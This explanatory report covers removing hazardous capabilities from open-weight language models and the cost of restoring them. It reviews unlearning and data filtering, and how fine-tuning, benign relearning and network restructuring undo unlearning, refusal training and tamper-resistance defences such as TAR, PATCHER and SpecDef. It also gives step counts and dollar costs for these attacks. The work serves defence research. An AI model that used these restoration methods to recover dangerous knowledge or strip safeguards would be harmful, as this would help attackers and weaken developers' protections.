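# The Cost of Removing Capabilities from Open-Weight AI Models and the Cost of Restoring Them

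## What is being removed and restored, and how are the two costs counted?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some large language models are released this way, while others stay on their developer's servers and the public can use them only through a website or a paid interface. Open weights let researchers inspect a model and let small firms build on it cheaply. They also give everyone who downloads the model any dangerous capabilities it has, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons or skill at breaking into computer systems.

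A developer can try to remove a capability of that kind before publishing the model. Removal means any step meant to rid the model of the capability, and restoration means any step by which someone else gives it back to the released model. Both cost money. Removal won't protect anyone for long if restoration costs a few dollars, but it achieves most of what a developer could want if restoration costs as much as building a new model.

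### Weights, tokens and training

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A modern language model has billions of weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little after every batch to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

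Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a comparatively small dataset. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The alternative freezes the original weights and trains small added adapters, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original as a correction. The two thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original, so training needs far less memory and can run on far cheaper hardware.

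Once other people have copied a published model's files, the developer cannot delete or repair those copies or see how they are used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs either remain on the developer's servers or come as separate software that a user can switch off. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, which an attacker is free to change. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, not only as released.

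### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Developers can do three different things about a dangerous capability, and strictly speaking only two of them remove it.

Refusal training is the usual method. During fine-tuning, the developer rewards answers that decline harmful requests, and the model learns to decline similar ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), treats this as part of safety alignment, which sets hard boundaries on a model's behaviour. The knowledge needed to answer the declined requests stays in the weights.

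Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself, by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a capability it had learned. The method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed gives an idea of how this works. It fine-tunes the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The method computes the forget term by feeding the model text on the hazardous topic and measuring the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The penalty grows with their distance from a target, which the researchers set by shifting the original activations in the direction that separates the prompt "you are a novice" at the topic from the prompt "you are an expert". The retain term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, and α sets the relative weight of the two penalties. Experiments are needed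 to determine whether this kind of training deletes knowledge or only blocks access to it, and much of the restoration cost depends on the answer.

Data filtering acts earliest. The developer leaves material on the topic out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data. EleutherAI's accompanying post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, contrasts filtering with refusal, explaining that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help with one, even if it never refuses a question.

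A removed capability can be restored by fine-tuning, distillation or retrieval. Fine-tuning trains the capability back into the weights using suitable text or examples, which requires a training set and some chips. Distillation is a kind of fine-tuning in which the model is trained to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires access to a model that has the capability and can be brought to show it. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the missing information in the model's input, for instance through a search tool, so it requires a good collection of reference material. It works because language models can pick up facts and patterns from their input without any change to their parameters, which van Duijn and colleagues call in-context learning.

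### WMDP-Bio, the usual stand-in

Researchers need a test to tell whether a capability has been removed or restored. A public test of real bioweapons skill would help people acquire that skill, so they test related knowledge instead. They usually use the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues introduced. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the full set cost over $200,000 to produce. One biology question asks which viral vectors, the carrier viruses used in gene therapy, work well in both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is ordinary laboratory knowledge, but someone who could engineer a virus would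 also be likely to know it.

Sources give different sizes for the test. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes the public release as having 3,668. EleutherAI puts the biology part, WMDP-Bio, at about 1,200.

Blind guessing scores 25%, so a model near that level probably lacks the background it would need to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, as Li and colleagues point out, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. In any restoration experiment that uses this test, a recovered score therefore shows that the model has the facts again, but not that it could guide anyone through laboratory work.

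There is some evidence that the proxy tracks the knowledge it stands in for. The team that wrote the test withheld 122 biology questions it judged too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can reach 40% on the raw test without knowing any virology. They therefore used two modified versions. One has 868 questions, left after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

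In a typical result, Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. An attack that then raised the score to about 47% would recover half of the lost points. Studies differ on how much recovery they count as restoration, which is one reason their costs are not directly comparable.

### What the two sides spend

Removal cost is what the developer spends in compute, data and labour, plus any usefulness the model loses. Restoration cost counts the same things for whoever restores the capability. Tamper resistance is how much modification a model withstands before a removed capability returns. EleutherAI distinguishes it from robustness. The group does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes tamper resistance is enough against people who have little data. Restoration cost measures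 tamper resistance, and researchers report it in different units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Arithmetic that the hardware performs | Data, skill |
| Tokens | Text that the model processes, repeats included | Size of the model, quality of the text |
| Steps | Number of times the weights change | Text per step, size of the model |
| GPU-hours | Chips multiplied by running time | Speed of the chips, efficiency of the code |
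| Money | Price of chips, services or data | Often the labour |
| Access to data | Whether the attacker can get suitable material | How well training on it works |
| Expertise | Skill that the work demands | Tools that let others skip the work |
| Lost usefulness | Fall in scores on ordinary tasks | Damage to skills that nobody tested |

Papers on attacks very often report steps, a more misleading unit than most of these. One step is one update of the weights after one batch of text. A thousand steps with 4 passages per batch and 512 tokens per passage process about 2 million tokens. A thousand steps with 64 passages of 4,096 tokens process 262 million, which is 128 times as many. If the larger attack is also run on a model with ten times the parameters, it takes 1,280 times as much arithmetic, but both attacks are still reported as "1,000 steps". A defence that survived 1,000 steps in one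 paper may therefore be far weaker than one that survived 500 in another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to rank their own attack against earlier ones, but they call such set-ups difficult to compare and instead give three counts side by side: unique examples, total steps, and steps multiplied by batch size.

Training operations are a steadier measure, and a simple rule estimates them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

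*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the rule C ≈ 6ND for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four are on the backward pass, when the training program calculates how to change the weights. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters. With LoRA, the factor drops to roughly four because the program doesn't need to calculate changes for the frozen weights.

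Suppose a developer trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Someone later fine-tunes all the parameters on 10 million tokens, which takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The model is the same size in both cases, so fine-tuning takes one ten-thousandth of the operations because it uses one ten-thousandth of the tokens. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, pretraining would take about 417 hours and fine-tuning two and a half minutes.

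An attack by O'Brien and colleagues shows how these units convert. They fine-tuned their models for up to about 10,000 steps, with 16 passages per batch and up to 2,048 tokens per passage, for a total of 305 million tokens in two passes over the same papers. By the rule, full fine-tuning of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, it would cost $136, which is less than the step count might suggest.

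The dollar figures also need careful reading. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for under $200 of compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an attack through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service that used ten adversarial examples and cost less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore also vulnerable wherever the provider sells fine-tuning, though the provider can withdraw the service. Neither figure fully accounts for the labour behind the attack. More importantly, both are a poor guide to the cost of teaching a model something it lacks, because the attacks undid refusals and the knowledge was already in the weights.

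For that harder job, chips may not be the main constraint. O'Brien and colleagues reason that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and experience to run several thousand, so extra steps add little to the cost. They suspect that the bottleneck is good training text, and cite the $200,000 spent on WMDP as a hint of its cost. That figure is only a loose guide, because Li and colleagues give it for the test questions, not for the scientific papers an attacker would train on. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of building a hazardous dataset relates to the effect of training on it.

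Expertise can't be given a price. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into ordinary users, who rely on tools made by others; skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning software; professional teams that can retrain a whole model; and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. The same restoration can be trivial for a professional team and impossible for an ordinary user until someone publishes a modified copy of the model.

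Lost usefulness is the part of the developer's removal cost that is easiest to overlook. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Zephyr-7B fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% after unlearning, and the larger Yi-34B fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the losses were uneven across subjects. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, so vaccine researchers and network defenders would bear that part of the cost.

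### Expensive compared with what?

Even an exact restoration cost would not be enough to determine who has the advantage, because it can be compared with at least three things.

One baseline for the attacker's compute is the compute the developer used for removal. Suppose the developer of the invented model unlearned a topic by training on 5 million tokens, which took 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the attacker needed 10 million tokens to bring it back. The attacker used twice as much compute as the developer, but both amounts are trivial. This comparison also makes data filtering look bad, because a filter has to process the whole pretraining corpus while an attacker trains on one topic. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.83% of the compute that went into training. For the invented model, that share would be about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 80 times what the attacker used, whether or not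 the attack succeeded. Developers need this comparison for budgeting, but it is a bad measure of how well a removal works.

A more demanding standard compares the attacker's cost with the cost of training from scratch. By this standard, the attacker of the invented model looks very strong, having spent one ten-thousandth of what a new model would take. Tse and colleagues have this standard in mind when they describe tamper-resistance research as an attempt to make the cost of undoing safeguards closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning. The cost of training from scratch is also the upper limit on what removal can achieve, because an attacker who can afford to train an equally good model doesn't need the released one.

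The remaining measure is the cost of switching to another model. If one of similar quality is free to download and still has the capability, the attacker can use it instead, and even a careful removal hasn't changed what the attacker can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* frames this as marginal risk, the extent to which a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. By this measure, the verdict in the invented case depends on what other developers have published, not on what either party spends.

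An attacker who cares only about the capability will choose the cheapest of three options: restoring it, training a new model, or switching to another. Raising the cost of restoration therefore helps only until one of the other two becomes cheaper. A decision about release often depends on the cost of switching, which is the least stable of the three. A removal that is pointless today, because a rival model offers the same knowledge, would start to matter if the cleaned model were the most capable one available. This reasoning can also fail when every developer uses it to justify a release. Each release adds little risk beyond that of the other models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these small additions can sum to a large increase.

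## Why do capabilities removed after training come back so cheaply?

A developer can make a model unlearn a capability with less than an hour of computing, and in most published tests someone else can restore it at least as quickly. The leading explanation is that unlearning suppresses the capability but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. The evidence for this is good, though stronger for knowledge from pretraining than for facts researchers taught the model later.

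### How unlearning works

The simplest method is gradient ascent. In ordinary training, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and training changes the weights to make this loss smaller. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the unwanted text, so that the correct continuation becomes less and less likely. Developers usually add a term that keeps the loss low on other text, which turns the method into "gradient difference". Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the objective as:

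L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

Setting α to zero gives pure gradient ascent. The objective's weakness is that its first term has no lower bound. L_forget is about 0.7 when p is one half, 6.9 when p is one in a thousand, and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Training can therefore keep lowering the first term long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and each further update disturbs weights that other abilities share.

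Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with this by adapting preference training, in which a developer shows a model a better and a worse answer and rewards it for favouring the better one. NPO keeps only the worse answer. If p is now the probability of a whole unwanted answer and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, the loss is:

L = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss levels off at zero as p falls. With the constant β set to 1, an update starts out as strong as in gradient ascent, but has only 2% of that strength once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. The training therefore nearly stops on its own, which protects the rest of the model.

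Another family of methods ignores the answers and scrambles the model's internal processing. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a simpler form of the method by Li and colleagues that used novice and expert prompts. It replaces the target derived from those prompts with a random one:

L = mean of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

h(t) is the model's activations at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activations there. The random direction u stays fixed, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second term is the same retain penalty as in the earlier method. Circuit breaking has a similar aim but no fixed target. The version O'Brien and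 colleagues used trains small adapters at six layers until the activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones.

All of this takes little compute. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) timed the methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, using one Nvidia A100 chip. Gradient ascent took 42.5 minutes, and a method that edits representations took 18.2 minutes. Even at $4 per GPU-hour, each run would cost less than $3.

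The main drawback of removing a capability is that the model becomes less useful overall. When Das and Roy lowered the average score on WMDP's three subjects to about 40%, gradient ascent also cut the MMLU score from 67.4% to 56.8%. The representation method left it at 62.5%, though it removed slightly less of the targeted knowledge. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.4 to 14.9 under gradient ascent and to 9.9 under the representation method.

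A capability can look completely removed if nobody tampers with the model. *RA²* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio after RMU, barely above guessing. Adding a harmless question before the hazardous one, to test whether a change of context would bring the knowledge back, raised the score only to 27.7%.

### How quickly the capability returns

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of how much training it takes to restore removed capabilities in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, whose main theorem limits what defences can gain by slowing training down. They collected publicly released versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the appendix calls the base model Llama-3-8B-Instruct) that other researchers had modified after training, using nine methods. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, six per step, and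 tested it on 255 others. A run ended when the model scored above 60%, when its perplexity doubled, or after 510 steps. They repeated each run with three random seeds and varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

| Removal method | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60%, lowest learning rate | Steps at 10 times that rate | Steps at 30 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
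| None (original model) | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | Not reached (44.4% after 510) | 70 | 50 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6% after 510) | 40 | 46 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8% after 510) | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | About 300, not in every run | 23 | 23 |

At the two higher rates, all nine methods failed within 20 to 70 steps on average. A developer who tested only at the lowest rate could be misled. Gradient difference, for example, withstood more than 500 steps at that rate, but an attacker using a rate ten times higher would need about 70.

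The original model scored only 48%, well below 60%, so part of each run taught the model something new, perhaps only how to handle this style of question. The original model also needed 10 to 20 steps at the higher rates to reach 60%. The fairest measure of what unlearning added is the difference in steps between the unlearned model and the original, which for RMU at the middle rate was 10 steps, or 60 more questions.

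The attack costs almost no money. Thirty steps use 180 questions. Assuming 200 tokens per question, the 6ND rule gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about four seconds on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Loading the model would take longer. The questions are public, but an attacker interested in a topic without a public question set would have to find other material.

Das and Roy ran a smaller attack in which they trained adapters on just 100 biology questions. After removal by gradient ascent, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 38.9% to 52.4% in 10 steps and to 61.0% in 25. The original model had scored 64.8%, so 25 steps reversed about 85% of the drop. The representation method resisted the attack slightly better, with a score of 55.6% after 25 steps, but the score reached 63.8% by step 100.

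The same paper introduces LOCUS, a method that resisted the attack for longer. It swaps activations between hazardous prompts and closely matched harmless ones to find which parts of the network the capability depends on. Within those parts, it dampens the directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, then trains about 1% of the weights to remove the capability, avoiding changes that would hurt ordinary tasks. The process took 32.5 minutes and left MMLU at 64.9%. Under the same attack, the LOCUS model's score rose from 37.8% to 44.5% in 25 steps and to 58.4% in 100. An attacker therefore needs more than four times as many steps to reach the level that returned in 25 steps after gradient ascent, which is a real improvement but still a trivial amount of compute.

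### Suppressed rather than erased

The losses above measure the model's outputs or its activations at certain layers, not whether a fact is still in the weights. Once those measurements reach their targets, the loss gives little reason to change the weights further. If a small change can block or divert the knowledge, nothing in the objective favours the much harder job of finding and overwriting it. Jain and colleagues, quoted at the start of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, call such a change a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. An attacker then only has to undo the wrapper, which would explain why a few dozen steps are enough.

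Fast relearning fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the attacker might be teaching the model the material again. WMDP is a poor test here because some of its questions rely on the same information, so training on one can help the model answer another.

Deeb and Roger ran an experiment in 2024 to rule this out. They used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU questions, a version of WMDP with much of the overlap removed, and birth years for people with randomly generated names, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions and unlearned all five. Then they trained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model guess the year of another, so any recovery on the fifth part had to come from knowledge still in the model.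 As a check, they ran the same training on a model that had not first been taught the invented birth years, and it scored only 31.2%.

Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining on some of the removed facts brought accuracy on the rest to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same training. Retraining still recovered the years the model was supposed to have forgotten when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the questions it was meant to spare had dropped to 25%.

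The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes points earned by guessing. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, or about 82% of its score above chance. This is worse for the developer than fast relearning alone, because someone who has only part of the removed material can use it to recover most of the rest.

The birthdays were harder to recover after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was under 35%, close to what guessing would give, although RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove permanently. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then measure how well it forgets them.

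Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also restore a removed capability, which it couldn't do if the knowledge were gone. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as in their deliberate attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, whereas models trained on filtered data gained no biothreat knowledge. Restoring a capability this way requires neither hazardous material nor bad intentions, so a company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents might do it without noticing.

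*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined which harmless text restores removed capabilities. Earlier work had concluded that text on a related topic worked best, but it had trained models for more steps on that text than on other text. With equal steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, training on "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as training on passages about Harry Potter.

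The researchers suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made a model trained on the set unlearn ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same ten people did not recover the names, even though the training text often contained them. Training on "What is the full name of the author born in ..." questions about different authors brought the names back after a few updates.

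Yoon and colleagues give a more specific version of the wrapper explanation. All the unwanted answers began with nearly the same words ("The full name of the author is ..."), and unlearning lowered the probability of this shared opening more than that of the names. Once training on unrelated examples made the opening likely again, the model also produced the names again. They also found that training small adapters, which takes less compute than training the whole model, restored the names faster.

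It is unclear how far this applies to hazardous knowledge, because the model had learned about the TOFU authors, like the birthdays, from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on related text can revive deleted answers that the text does not contain. An update on one text also shifts the probabilities of others. But the paper's assumptions, too, hold only for knowledge that came from fine-tuning. The case that pretrained knowledge is suppressed therefore rests mainly on Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and on the WikiText result.

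### What would count as erasure?

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different from what they are now. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Checking this directly would require training the model many times with different answers, so in practice researchers need a substitute.

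*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that store facts as links in a graph, uses a more practical standard. It gives the same further training to the unlearned model and to a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted facts. If the unlearned model then does better on the unwanted facts, some of the old knowledge must have survived. The paper notes that most unlearning methods for vision models fail a test of this kind, because training on the retained data alone brings back the forgotten material in the unlearned model but not in a retrained one. For a large language model, the expensive part of this test is retraining from scratch.

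Without such a twin, a developer might mistake a slow recovery for an especially thorough erasure. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and was then fine-tuned on a version with some rules missing. The longer this fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the network needed to relearn the missing rules. For rules at the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning them from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression.

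Evidence from inside the model is also inconclusive. Das and Roy trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. In the original Qwen3-8B, the probes were right more than 76% of the time in the late layers. After gradient ascent or the representation method, they were still right about 67% to 68% of the time in the middle layers, which supports the suppression account. After LOCUS, their accuracy fell to about 31.5% in the layers it had targeted, not far above guessing. Yet 100 steps of training after LOCUS restored the model's score to 58.4%, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. Some of that recovery may have been new learning, since the comparison included no model that had never known the material. Das and Roy claim only that LOCUS delays recovery.

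By these standards, none of the post-training methods that Rosati and colleagues compared comes close to erasure, and LOCUS is at best a partial advance. Yoon and colleagues got a better result by writing many paraphrases of the unwanted questions before unlearning them. This forced the training to act on the names instead of the shared wording, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names did not come back at all. It also did less damage to what the model knew about the other authors. However, the attack consisted of harmless questions about other people, and the facts were of the kind that seems easiest to remove. The result doesn't show how the method would hold up against someone training directly on hazardous biology.

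A more promising approach is to avoid reusing the old weights. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues, who used distillation on filtered data to produce models that resisted restoration. A new model that learns only from another model's outputs on harmless text doesn't inherit its hidden hazardous knowledge, unless those outputs pass it on. Lee and colleagues tested models of at most 500 million parameters, against attacks of at most 500 steps. At larger scale, the developer would also have to pay to train another model, which would cost far more than the few dollars spent on ordinary unlearning.

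## Can a model be hardened so that restoration costs more?

None of the unlearning methods described so far prepares the model for the fine-tuning that may follow its release. Several groups have tried to add that preparation, some by training the model against simulated attacks and others by altering the network so that training takes more steps or each step costs more. These defences multiply the attacker's cost by anything from a few times to about a hundred, according to measurements made mostly by their inventors. An attacker who understands the defence can often bring the cost back down.

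### Training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known defence of the first kind, tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning and runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on text about the removed subject. In the outer loop, the developer checks how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. The developer then discards the copy and repeats the process, 750 times in all. In symbols, the outer loop minimises:

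λ × L_TR(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)

θ is the weights the developer will publish, and attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. L_TR is high when the attack has succeeded, L_retain protects ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues designed L_TR to reward high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy's next-token predictions stay as uncertain as possible. This kept the attacker's training loss high through all 64 steps of the attack. Maximizing that loss directly, the more obvious choice, raised it only for the first few steps, after which it fell as usual.

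Hardening takes the developer much more compute than ordinary unlearning. The two loops total 48,000 simulated attack steps, run on eight A100 chips, to guard against real attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps. With TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 28.1% on WMDP-Bio before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks, whereas the same attacks brought an RMU model back to 64.9%. But TAR also made the model less useful, lowering its score on the unrelated parts of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%. A gentler setting of λ kept that score at 62.5% but let WMDP-Bio recover to 39.9%.

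TAR protects best against attacks that the developer simulated in training. One type of attack raised the WMDP-Bio score to 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of the training, but the score stayed at 29.7% when they included it. They also had to correct their first results because a software fault had made the test attacks present their data in orders already used in training. With the fault fixed, the defence still lasted for 500 steps, but its strength at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, as an outside team had found. In the relearning comparison by Rosati and colleagues, TAR lasted about 66 steps at the higher learning rates, compared with 10 to 20 for the original model. Part of the gap between 66 and 500 steps may come from the training material, since Rosati and colleagues trained on WMDP questions and Tamirisa and colleagues on biology text.

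Longer simulated attacks give longer protection, but running a new one for every update soon becomes unaffordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps on safe answers, using the loss:

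L = α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

The first term trains the model to answer safely even with the attack added to its weights, and the second trains the unmodified model to do the same. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence updates would have taken 4.5 million.

The paper also works out how far the defender's training signal can be from the ideal one. When the simulated attack is no longer than the real one and uses the same data, the relative error is at most about:

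η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

T_train is the length of the simulated attack, T_test is the length of the real attack, η is the learning rate, and the other symbols are constants that describe the shape of the losses. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term. Whatever the developer does, the first term grows with the length of the real attack, which the attacker chooses after the release.

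PATCHER takes little compute for the developer to apply. It took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 for TAR. A version that runs attack and defence side by side took 1.55 hours but used about twice the memory. The test attack trained every weight for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful and 800 mathematical examples. Afterwards, the PATCHER model gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one test set, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. When the harmful examples came from a source unlike the one used in the defence, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit disappeared. Protection also weakened as the attack dataset grew, and simulating more than about 300 attack steps brought little further gain. PATCHER protects refusals, so these results do not show that it would keep an unlearned subject from returning.

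### Forcing smaller steps

A second kind of defence does not try to foresee particular attacks. It makes the whole model hard to train, and the reason it works is easiest to see with a single weight w. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The slope is hw, so one training step with learning rate η gives:

new w = w − η × h × w = (1 − ηh) × w

The weight moves towards the minimum at zero only if η is less than 2/h. With a larger η, each step overshoots and lands further away than the last.

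A real model's weights can move in many directions, and in plain gradient descent the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose restoring a capability means moving along a direction with curvature 1, while another direction has curvature 10,000. The learning rate must stay below 0.0002, so each step covers at most 0.02% of the remaining distance. Getting halfway takes about 3,500 steps, whereas without the high-curvature direction, a learning rate of 0.5 would get there in one step.

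A developer can create a direction of high curvature in the loss without changing what the model does. For example, suppose a tiny network computes y = w₂ × w₁ × x, with both weights equal to 1. Changing w₁ to 1,000 and w₂ to 0.001 leaves every output the same. But if the loss is half the squared error, its curvature with respect to w₂ is (w₁x)², so it grows a millionfold.

SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, works on whole weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α, then inserts an extra layer beside each modified layer to cancel the effect. The researchers prove that the singular values set a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, although this bound can be low if the matrices involved are badly aligned.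 Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds, and scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than about one point even when α was a billion.

With SpecDef's α set to 10,000, an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B became useless within about ten steps of fine-tuning at every learning rate tested, and its WMDP-Bio score was still around 20%. Rosati and colleagues count that as a success because the attacker wants a working model. Three optimisers designed for uneven curvature also failed once α was high enough. However, SpecDef obstructs harmless fine-tuning just as much, and setting α too low can make training faster.

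### The limit on slowing training down

These results assume that the attacker trains the published network as it is. Rosati and colleagues also consider an attacker who restructures it first, and prove a limit that applies to their own method. If the largest singular value in the defended network is M, a network k times as large can compute the same outputs with a largest singular value of no more than:

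M^(1/k)

If M is a million, a network twice as large reduces M to 1,000, and one six times as large reduces it to 10. So even if the defender makes M much larger, the attacker's network only has to grow in proportion to the number of digits in M.

They measured the attacker's memory use and time per step on a 360-million-parameter model with SpecDef applied to every layer. With α set to ten million, the attacker needed a model about ten times the size of the defended one. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per step rose less than threefold, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

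The proof covers defences that slow training by raising curvature while leaving the model's outputs nearly unchanged. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices have bounded slopes and curvature. Under those conditions, only the weight matrices can supply the extra curvature, and the attacker can dilute it. The result holds for simple feed-forward networks and, under further technical conditions, for common designs such as transformers. It also assumes that the attacker knows what the defender did. Someone who fine-tunes the model unaware of the defence would still fail, so Rosati and colleagues recommend the method against accidents but not against determined opponents.

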